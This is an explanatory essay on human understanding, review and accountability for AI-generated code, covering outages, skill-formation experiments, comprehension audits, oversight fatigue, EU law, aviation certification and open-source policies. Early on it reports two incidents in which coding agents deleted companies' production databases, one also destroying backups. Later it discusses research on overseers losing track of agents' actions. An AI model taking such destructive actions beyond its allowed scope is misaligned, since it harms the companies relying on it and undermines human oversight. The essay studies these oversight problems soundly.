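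Both accounts could be partly true, because "AI-assisted" covers much more than "AI-written". If an engineer asks an AI model for advice and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no generated code for a reviewer to find. Amazon has an interest in defending AI tools, since it sells them, but it also knows more about its own outages than outsiders do. The reported rule shows at most that managers were worried. It isn't evidence that unread code caused the outages, or that a senior engineer's signature would have prevented them.

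Some failures certainly involved agents. Woodruff mentions two in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026. The second deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups. Restricting what the agent can delete would prevent this kind of accident, but reviewing pull requests doesn't, because the agent acts directly on the live system.

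In November 2026, Microsoft's email and other services failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. According to Woodruff's account of the company's first report, the cause was a faulty fix that Microsoft had released in July to the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to its office software. The fix made a server stop responding under a certain kind of load, but it had run around the world for more than three months without harming anyone.

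Then several ordinary things happened on the same day. Microsoft Teams switched to a gateway it shared with email, and nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason. When American usage peaked, servers began to lock up. The traffic-routing system moved users from those servers to the remaining ones, which then became overloaded too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Engineers couldn't fix the problem by rolling back the latest release, because the fault was months old.

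Woodruff describes the fix as human-written code that had gone through proper review. If so, it is a fair example of what human review can miss, and unread AI-written code should be compared with reviewed human code rather than with perfection. To catch the fault in July, a reviewer would have had to foresee how the servers would behave under a load that didn't occur until November, and a tester would have had to think of simulating it.

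## Whether understanding survives when AI writes the code

When a system fails in a way nobody foresaw, people have to work out why. They need to know the system well to do this, but they get less practice as a machine does more of the everyday work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with the operators of industrial plants.

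Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. Operators then spend most of their time watching the machine, and take over only when it can't handle a situation. Taking over is harder than the ordinary work, because something unusual has happened and the operator may not have run the plant by hand for months. Watching gives operators little practice at running the plant, and Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where hardly anything happened.

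The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and still had those skills, but Bainbridge warned that later operators would not. A company could therefore automate for years before it noticed any harm. Many of the programmers who now supervise coding agents also learned by writing code themselves. They often have more time than plant operators, who may have only minutes to act, because they can roll back a faulty change and spend a day reading the code.

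### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

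Developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but also calls it 17%. Either figure is a large effect. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one such experiment in 100. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

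Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. But all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing them taught people about the library.

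They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

| What the developer did | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
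| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 developers in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. Effort alone did not seem to help, since people who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

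The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it does not measure what participants would remember a month later. The researchers had told them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn Trio. Someone who expects to use a library for years has more reason to learn it, though a deadline can discourage them from taking the time. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation from the user, but they did not test this.

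### Explaining code before using it

If asking questions protects understanding, a tool could help by making people do something similar. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested such a tool in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. The 78 participants were students or recent graduates of short coding courses, all novices, so the results may not apply to experienced developers.

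Each participant had 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university courses. One group of 26 worked by hand, another used AI freely, and the third used AI with an "Explanation Gate". The gate blocked generated code until the participant had explained why it worked, and a second AI model marked the explanation. The model would reject an answer that only described what a button did, but accept one that explained, for instance, that the app waits for the database to confirm a change before updating the screen. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass.

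Sankaranarayanan then took AI away from everyone and put a bug in the part of the app that enrols a student in a course. The original code looked roughly like this:

`const res = await fetch('/enroll'); if (res.ok) { updateUI(); } else { rollback(); }`

The word `await` makes the program wait for the server's reply. If the server accepts the enrolment, the course appears on the screen, and if not, the program undoes the change. The buggy code lacked `await` and the check, so the course appeared even when the server had not saved it, then vanished when the student reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

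| | By hand | AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time to build it | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Failed to fix the bug | 8 of 26 (30.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

The gate added about 16 minutes and halved the failures, and its users still finished well before the people who worked by hand. But with only 26 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from about 14 to 63 percentage points. People who worked by hand had also built less of the app, which may have left them with less code to search.

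The gate may look better here than it would elsewhere, because participants had to answer a question about how their code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the app keeps, and the bug was in that part of the code. By the time the bug appeared, participants had faced the question between six and seven times on average. Among those in the gate group who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in another part of the app would have been a fairer test.

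Six people with unrestricted AI also fixed the bug. They had asked the AI for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This matches what Shen and Tamkin saw, although in both studies the participants chose what to ask.

A reasonable objection to both experiments is that they took the AI away, whereas a working programmer would still have it. A current coding agent would probably find a missing `await` in seconds. The lost skill matters more when the agent can't find the fault, or when a person has to check the agent's account of its work. Bainbridge expected automation to leave these tasks to people.

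### How the gap builds up

Both experiments lasted only an hour or two. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) followed 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden for eight weeks while they built apps in teams. Ahmad searched the students' 621 diary entries for ways that comprehension debt built up.

Some students pasted a whole file into ChatGPT, described the change they wanted and used whatever came back. This caused no trouble until a later stage of the project, when they had to change the code again. One student then had difficulty understanding "even simplest syntax of language". Other students used a chatbot that had no access to the rest of their project. The code it produced did not fit, and they did not always know enough to adapt it.

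Reliance could also become a habit. A student who used ChatGPT to get started with an unfamiliar framework wrote that it had become "a crutch". Others accepted wrong code because they didn't know enough to notice the errors. Ahmad points out that people often turn to AI because they don't know a subject, so those who most need to check its answers are the least able to. Telling them to check is therefore not enough.

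The same tools helped other students learn. Some asked for explanations or discovered functions they had not known about, and one rewrote generated code until it made sense before using it.

Diaries can show how a gap develops, but not how often it develops or how much of it AI causes. Ahmad had no comparison group of students working without AI, and students were copying code they didn't understand from websites long before chatbots existed.

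### Harm to the code and harm to people

Code written with AI help might be harder for anyone to understand, or it might be as clear as other code but less well known to the people responsible for it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility in an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers.

Some of the developers added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Different developers then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes if the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. Neither this difference nor the difference in the quality of their code was statistically significant.

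The result is reassuring but imprecise. The data are compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer 90 minutes or taking them 38 minutes longer. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to extend a solution finished, and the timings would leave out anyone who gave up because the code was confusing. But the finishers were split fairly evenly, with 40 working on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

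Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when people still directed most of the work. They want researchers to repeat it with coding agents and to study whether AI makes programs needlessly long. One participant who pushed the AI as far as it would go added 10,788 lines. About 90% were comments, tests and a large styling library, and the code got one of the best readability scores. But more lines can still mean more work to maintain the code.

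The developers who extended these solutions were all new to the code. In the Explanation Gate experiment, people had to repair their own app, and most of those who had used AI freely could not. The two results are compatible because AI-assisted code may be no harder for a newcomer to understand, while the person who had it generated may now understand it no better than a newcomer does. A team used to have at least one person, the author, who held what Naur called the theory of the code. Now it may have nobody who does, and tidier code would not solve this.

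Nobody knows how common this is. Company records, such as those Chen and Stratton analysed, count changes, comments and bug reports, but not what engineers learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". Data on AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while experiments can measure how people form new skills, but not on that scale. The paper therefore does not present current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' figures could look good whether or not learning is eroding, as long as their senior staff learned by writing code themselves.

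### When shallow review weakens reviewers

People who no longer write much code might still learn a program by reviewing it. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used AI models to pull claims from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from them by hand. According to the theory, reviewers who read a change closely get better at reviewing and learn how the program works. If generated code arrives too fast, reviewers skim it, so they learn less and are worse at reviewing the next change.

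Suppose a reviewer understands 80,000 lines of a 100,000-line program, and the team adds another 100,000 lines over a year. If the reviewer reads 80% of the new lines closely, they will still understand 80% of the program by then. If they read only 30% closely, they will understand 55%. More of the next year's changes will then involve unfamiliar code, which takes longer to review properly, so the reviewer will be more tempted to skim.

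According to the theory, reviewing can also get worse in other ways. Programmers who spend less time writing code may lose some of the knowledge they need to review it, and junior programmers learn less if nobody comments on their work in detail. Reviewers who leave individual lines to AI and concentrate on the overall design may lose track of how the code behaves, even if they pay close attention.

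Some practitioners, however, wrote that reviewing AI's code had made them better at spotting subtle bugs, and a suspicious reviewer who reads closely may improve with practice. The researchers think a team can influence whether reviewers improve, for example by requiring human review only for important changes so that people have time to read those properly.

The researchers call the theory proposed, not validated, and it records what people believe about review. In their own GitHub data, the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. The data therefore don't show people giving up on review, though they don't measure how closely anyone read the changes. The paper also cites research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more changes and commented less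 over time.

### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose that leading AI developers question their staff to find out whether they understand their code, ideally with outside examiners. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

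The auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The work may include hundreds of code changes. They study it and then, at short notice, call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Those people can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as every important part has someone who can explain it.

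How much they have to know depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work and made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

The last row keeps the standard realistic, because nobody can read the rules inside a large model. The people who built the model should still be able to explain the code that trains it.

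If they fail, they have to stop developing that work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors confirm that they have filled the gap. A minor gap leads to a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Managers could not punish individuals for their answers. When an expert on an important system leaves, the people who keep building on the expert's work would have about two months to learn it. Naur would have doubted that they could learn it from documents alone.

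Bodkin and colleagues base their concern partly on a decline in review comments per thousand lines at the organisations they studied. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor who used AI roughly tripled the amount of code they submitted. With comments per line at 36% of the earlier rate, a rough estimate is that the total number of comments rose to about 1.1 times its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over much more code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer problems worth mentioning.

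The idea of a minimum level of understanding comes from Lin and colleagues (2026), who argue that human oversight becomes meaningless below this "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". They propose regular checks of what people understand without AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues add a procedure with independent examiners, grades, appeals and a penalty for failing. But no experiment has established how much a person must understand for their approval to be meaningful, so the pass mark would depend on the examiners' judgement.

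### Cost, validity and the missing trial

A small number of audits can detect a widespread problem at a company. If people would fail audits on one piece of work in ten, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only one in 100, the chance is about 20%. Random audits can therefore show that a company is losing its understanding in general, but they will probably miss a single dangerous piece of code that nobody has read. Auditors can improve their chances of finding such code by also looking for warning signs, such as agents' work that people hardly inspected.

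The authors estimate that a pilot of this size would occupy two auditors full time for three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take about 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the time auditors need to learn how the company works. A large AI company could easily afford that. The bigger cost would come from failed audits, because they could delay a release, so managers would have a strong reason to press for lenient grades. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Most companies outside AI could not justify the expense, but they could occasionally have an engineer explain a change to a colleague.

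Spinellis warned that people are poor judges of how well they understand something, and an oral examination doesn't rely on that judgement. But it favours confident speakers, so under the proposal, auditors should allow for nerves and for people working in a second language. People might also cram, which would be a problem if the auditor wants to know what they understood when they approved the work, although someone who crams successfully does end up understanding it.

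The link between explaining code and being able to repair it is less certain. Auditors would ask about unusual cases and ways the code could fail, but nobody at the meeting would have to fix anything. In the Explanation Gate experiment, ten of the 26 people who explained their code well enough to pass the gate could not repair it half an hour later, though they were novices and an AI model did the marking.

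No company has tried comprehension audits. In the proposed pilot, auditors would grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement, but they could agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. If nearly everyone passed, it could mean that the staff understood their work or that the questions were too easy, and the proposal acknowledges that the pilot could not show which. One way to find out would be to plant a harmless fault in a test copy of each audited system and see whether the teams that passed find it sooner than the teams that failed.

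## Who is responsible for code that nobody read

Even if an AI reviewer found more faults than any engineer, a company might still want a named person to approve each release. Someone has to explain a failure to the people it harmed, compensate them and decide whether to withdraw the software. A model can draft the explanation, but it has no money to compensate anyone and can't lose a job. A slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course reads, "A computer can never be held accountable," and concludes that it must therefore never make a management decision.

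People who will bear the consequences of a failure also have a reason to pay for good checks and to refuse a release that worries them. Some decisions about software are about who should bear a risk. A stricter fraud check reduces a shop's losses to thieves but turns away more honest customers, and making the reviewer more accurate doesn't settle how many honest customers the shop should turn away to prevent one theft. Even Monperrus, who would drop most human review, would keep human approval where a named person is legally accountable for the code.

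A person can be responsible for code without reading it, just as the head of a hospital is responsible for operations they could not perform. But the head of a hospital chooses the surgeons and can close a ward, while someone who only approves code changes may control very little.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator in that position can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

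One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot, which can't work without them, handed control to the pilots. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

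American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. One mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall, but objects to how the rules divide responsibility. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot can be at fault for an accident caused by the way pilot and software interact.

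Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its screen indicated no dose. News reports blamed the computer. They appeared almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

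An engineer who approves generated code could easily end up like the pilots. Suppose the engineer has an hour a day to approve 40 changes, or 90 seconds each, and a manager complains whenever the queue grows. If one of those changes leaks customers' data, the record will show who approved it but not how little time they had. Amazon's reported rule that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes could be a safeguard or a crumple zone, depending on whether those engineers have time to review the changes and permission to reject them.

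The public-policy scholar Ben Green found a similar weakness in government rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't do the oversight they require. The policies can make matters worse by helping agencies justify using unreliable software and blame front-line staff when it fails. For example, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after face-recognition software matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

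Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have a say in whether to go ahead. A software company could meet a similar standard by planting harmless faults in its changes and counting how many its approvers catch. Comprehension audits would test whether the approvers understand the code.

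Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent also makes people worse at overseeing it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions and foresee what each step might damage, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers begin to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Because companies train models on human feedback, careless approvals could also reinforce the behaviour that people failed to check.

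Mitchell and colleagues want companies to keep human oversight but give overseers more support. Agents would interrupt people at the points that matter and help them understand again what is happening. Employers would rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. Some of the evidence is developers' own accounts, which can't establish how common the problem is. Still, a company that adds a human approver without any of these measures has little reason to expect the approver to catch many errors.

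### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Suppliers must design such a system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026.

Article 14 calls for evaluation and some understanding. The overseers must know what the system can and can't do, but nobody has to explain the model's weights or read its source code. The strictest provision covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

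The Act also requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. An engineer who has only 90 seconds to review each change gets no extra time by knowing about automation bias.

These duties are not yet in force. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that lawmakers postponed the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

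Most generated code will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act regulates AI systems, and an ordinary program doesn't usually become one just because a model wrote it. The online shop's learned fraud rule might count as an AI system, but it is unlikely to be high-risk. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

The law on defective products applies much more broadly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for the harm a defect causes, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

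The directive therefore requires only a responsible party, not that anyone read or understand the code. A company can't escape liability by showing that an engineer approved it. Employees are also less likely to become crumple zones, at least in court, because the claim is against the business rather than the employee who approved the code.

Unread code could still hurt a company in such a case. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown it to be likely. The company can rebut the presumption, but that will be hard if nobody there can explain what the program did. A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective,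 so this defence won't help a company whose engineers missed a discoverable fault because they didn't check the code.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. The customers abroad whose orders the shop refused would get nothing under it, since they lost only a purchase. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the harm that defects in the software cause.

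### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities ask how a team checked its code, as well as who is responsible for it. They accept a standard called DO-178C, which grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash, and 26 for software whose failure would have only a minor effect. Someone independent of the original work has to check 30 of the 71.

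The team must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. It must also review or analyse the source code. For the most critical software, the tests have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a plane should allow reverse thrust only when it is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever:

`if on_ground and lever_pulled: reverse_thrust()`

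Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. If a coding agent had also added `and hour >= 5`, tests based on the two requirements would never show the hour making a difference. The team would then find a condition that nobody had asked for and would have to justify or remove it. The method can't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

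Certification thus requires evaluation and a good deal of understanding, although the understanding can be divided among many people. DO-178C does let a team skip checking a code generator's output if the team has first qualified the generator, which for critical software means examining it about as strictly as the aircraft software itself. Osmani points out that AI models can't be certified the way older generators could, because they don't reliably give the same answer twice. A team can still use a model, but it has to check the generated code as thoroughly as human-written code.

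### Open-source projects

Volunteers who run open-source projects have written their own rules. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 that lets contributors use any AI tool, provided they read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and can answer questions about it. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and it doesn't allow AI to be used on its beginners' tasks, because those tasks exist to help people learn.

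The Linux kernel's guidance focuses more on legal responsibility. Every contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies their right to submit the code. An AI tool may not add this line. A person must review the generated code, sign for it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model. Under the kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, people are also expected to understand and defend what they submit.

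Both projects therefore require a person to understand and evaluate the code and take responsibility for it, which is more than the product liability directive demands of a company selling software. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, instead voted in April 2024 to ban AI-generated contributions, citing copyright, quality and ethics. None of these rules is easy to enforce, because maintainers can't always recognise generated code, and a contributor who doesn't understand a change can ask a model to answer the maintainers' questions.

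According to a count cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub had a policy on AI-assisted contributions. Of those 118, 78% allowed such contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

The researchers also surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The researchers also asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming the automatic tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

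| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for reorganised code, where the tests may not reveal a change. Hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code unexplained, whoever wrote it. The true gaps may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Reviewers who answer a survey like this may also feel more strongly about the subject than those who don't.

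Respondents didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but about 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 65% tended to postpone changes with vague, generic descriptions. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the missing reasons, tests and ownership that reviewers have to make up for. If a change takes five minutes to generate and an hour to check, ten contributors who submit one each spend 50 minutes in total and leave the maintainer with ten hours of checking.

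This may also hurt honest beginners. Some reviewers said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on changes that looked like unedited AI output. Another study, cited by Rahman and colleagues, estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

### Owners and readers

In September 2026, Osmani argued that every change needs an owner, even if nobody reads every line of it. How soon a team can stop reading every line depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss. Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code.

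He also helped write *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which includes the slogan "You land it, you own it". The team at Anthropic looks for the smallest amount of human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverted changes. Both are sensible to track, but neither measures whether the owners still understand the code.

The code for a new layout of a shop's order page is a good candidate to leave unread. Software can compare pictures of the old and new pages at many screen sizes, and a test can place an order at each size. If a button disappears anyway, the shop can restore the old page within minutes. The owner still has to look at the page, watch whether sales drop, and find out whether blind customers can still use it, which the pictures won't show.

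A payment calculation is also easy to check, because the team can run the old and new versions on past orders and compare every total. Mistakes cost more to undo, though. Suppose a shop with 10,000 orders a day overcharges by one cent on each. If it notices after one day, it owes customers $100. After 100 days it owes $10,000 spread over a million orders, and refunding them at a fee of 30 cents each would cost another $300,000. Somebody should therefore read the code that calculates the price. It may be only 20 lines long and take a few minutes to read, and the reader may notice a case, such as a new tax, for which the old version gives no correct total to compare against.

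In a medical-device controller, such as the software that sets how fast a pump delivers a drug, a mistake can be fatal, and tests have to cover awkward combinations of hardware and timing. The Therac-25's fault, for example, appeared when a technician entered an incorrect series of commands quickly. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, puts programs whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone in its strictest class, and manufacturers must document and verify the detailed design of these programs. Reading the code is also practical. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person could read a 10,000-line controller in 25 to 50 hours, which would cost far less than a recall. But people wrote the Therac-25's code and could read it, and it still had the fault, so the manufacturer would also need thorough tests and, ideally, proofs.

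Osmani's two costs are harder to apply to the shop's line that holds orders placed before 5 a.m. Anyone can delete the line in seconds, which makes it look as harmless as the page layout, but the shop has to notice the problem first. Until then, most of the harm falls on customers, who have no say in how carefully the shop checks. The owner of that change could do the job properly without reading the code, provided they asked what the rule was and knew that the shop was about to sell abroad.
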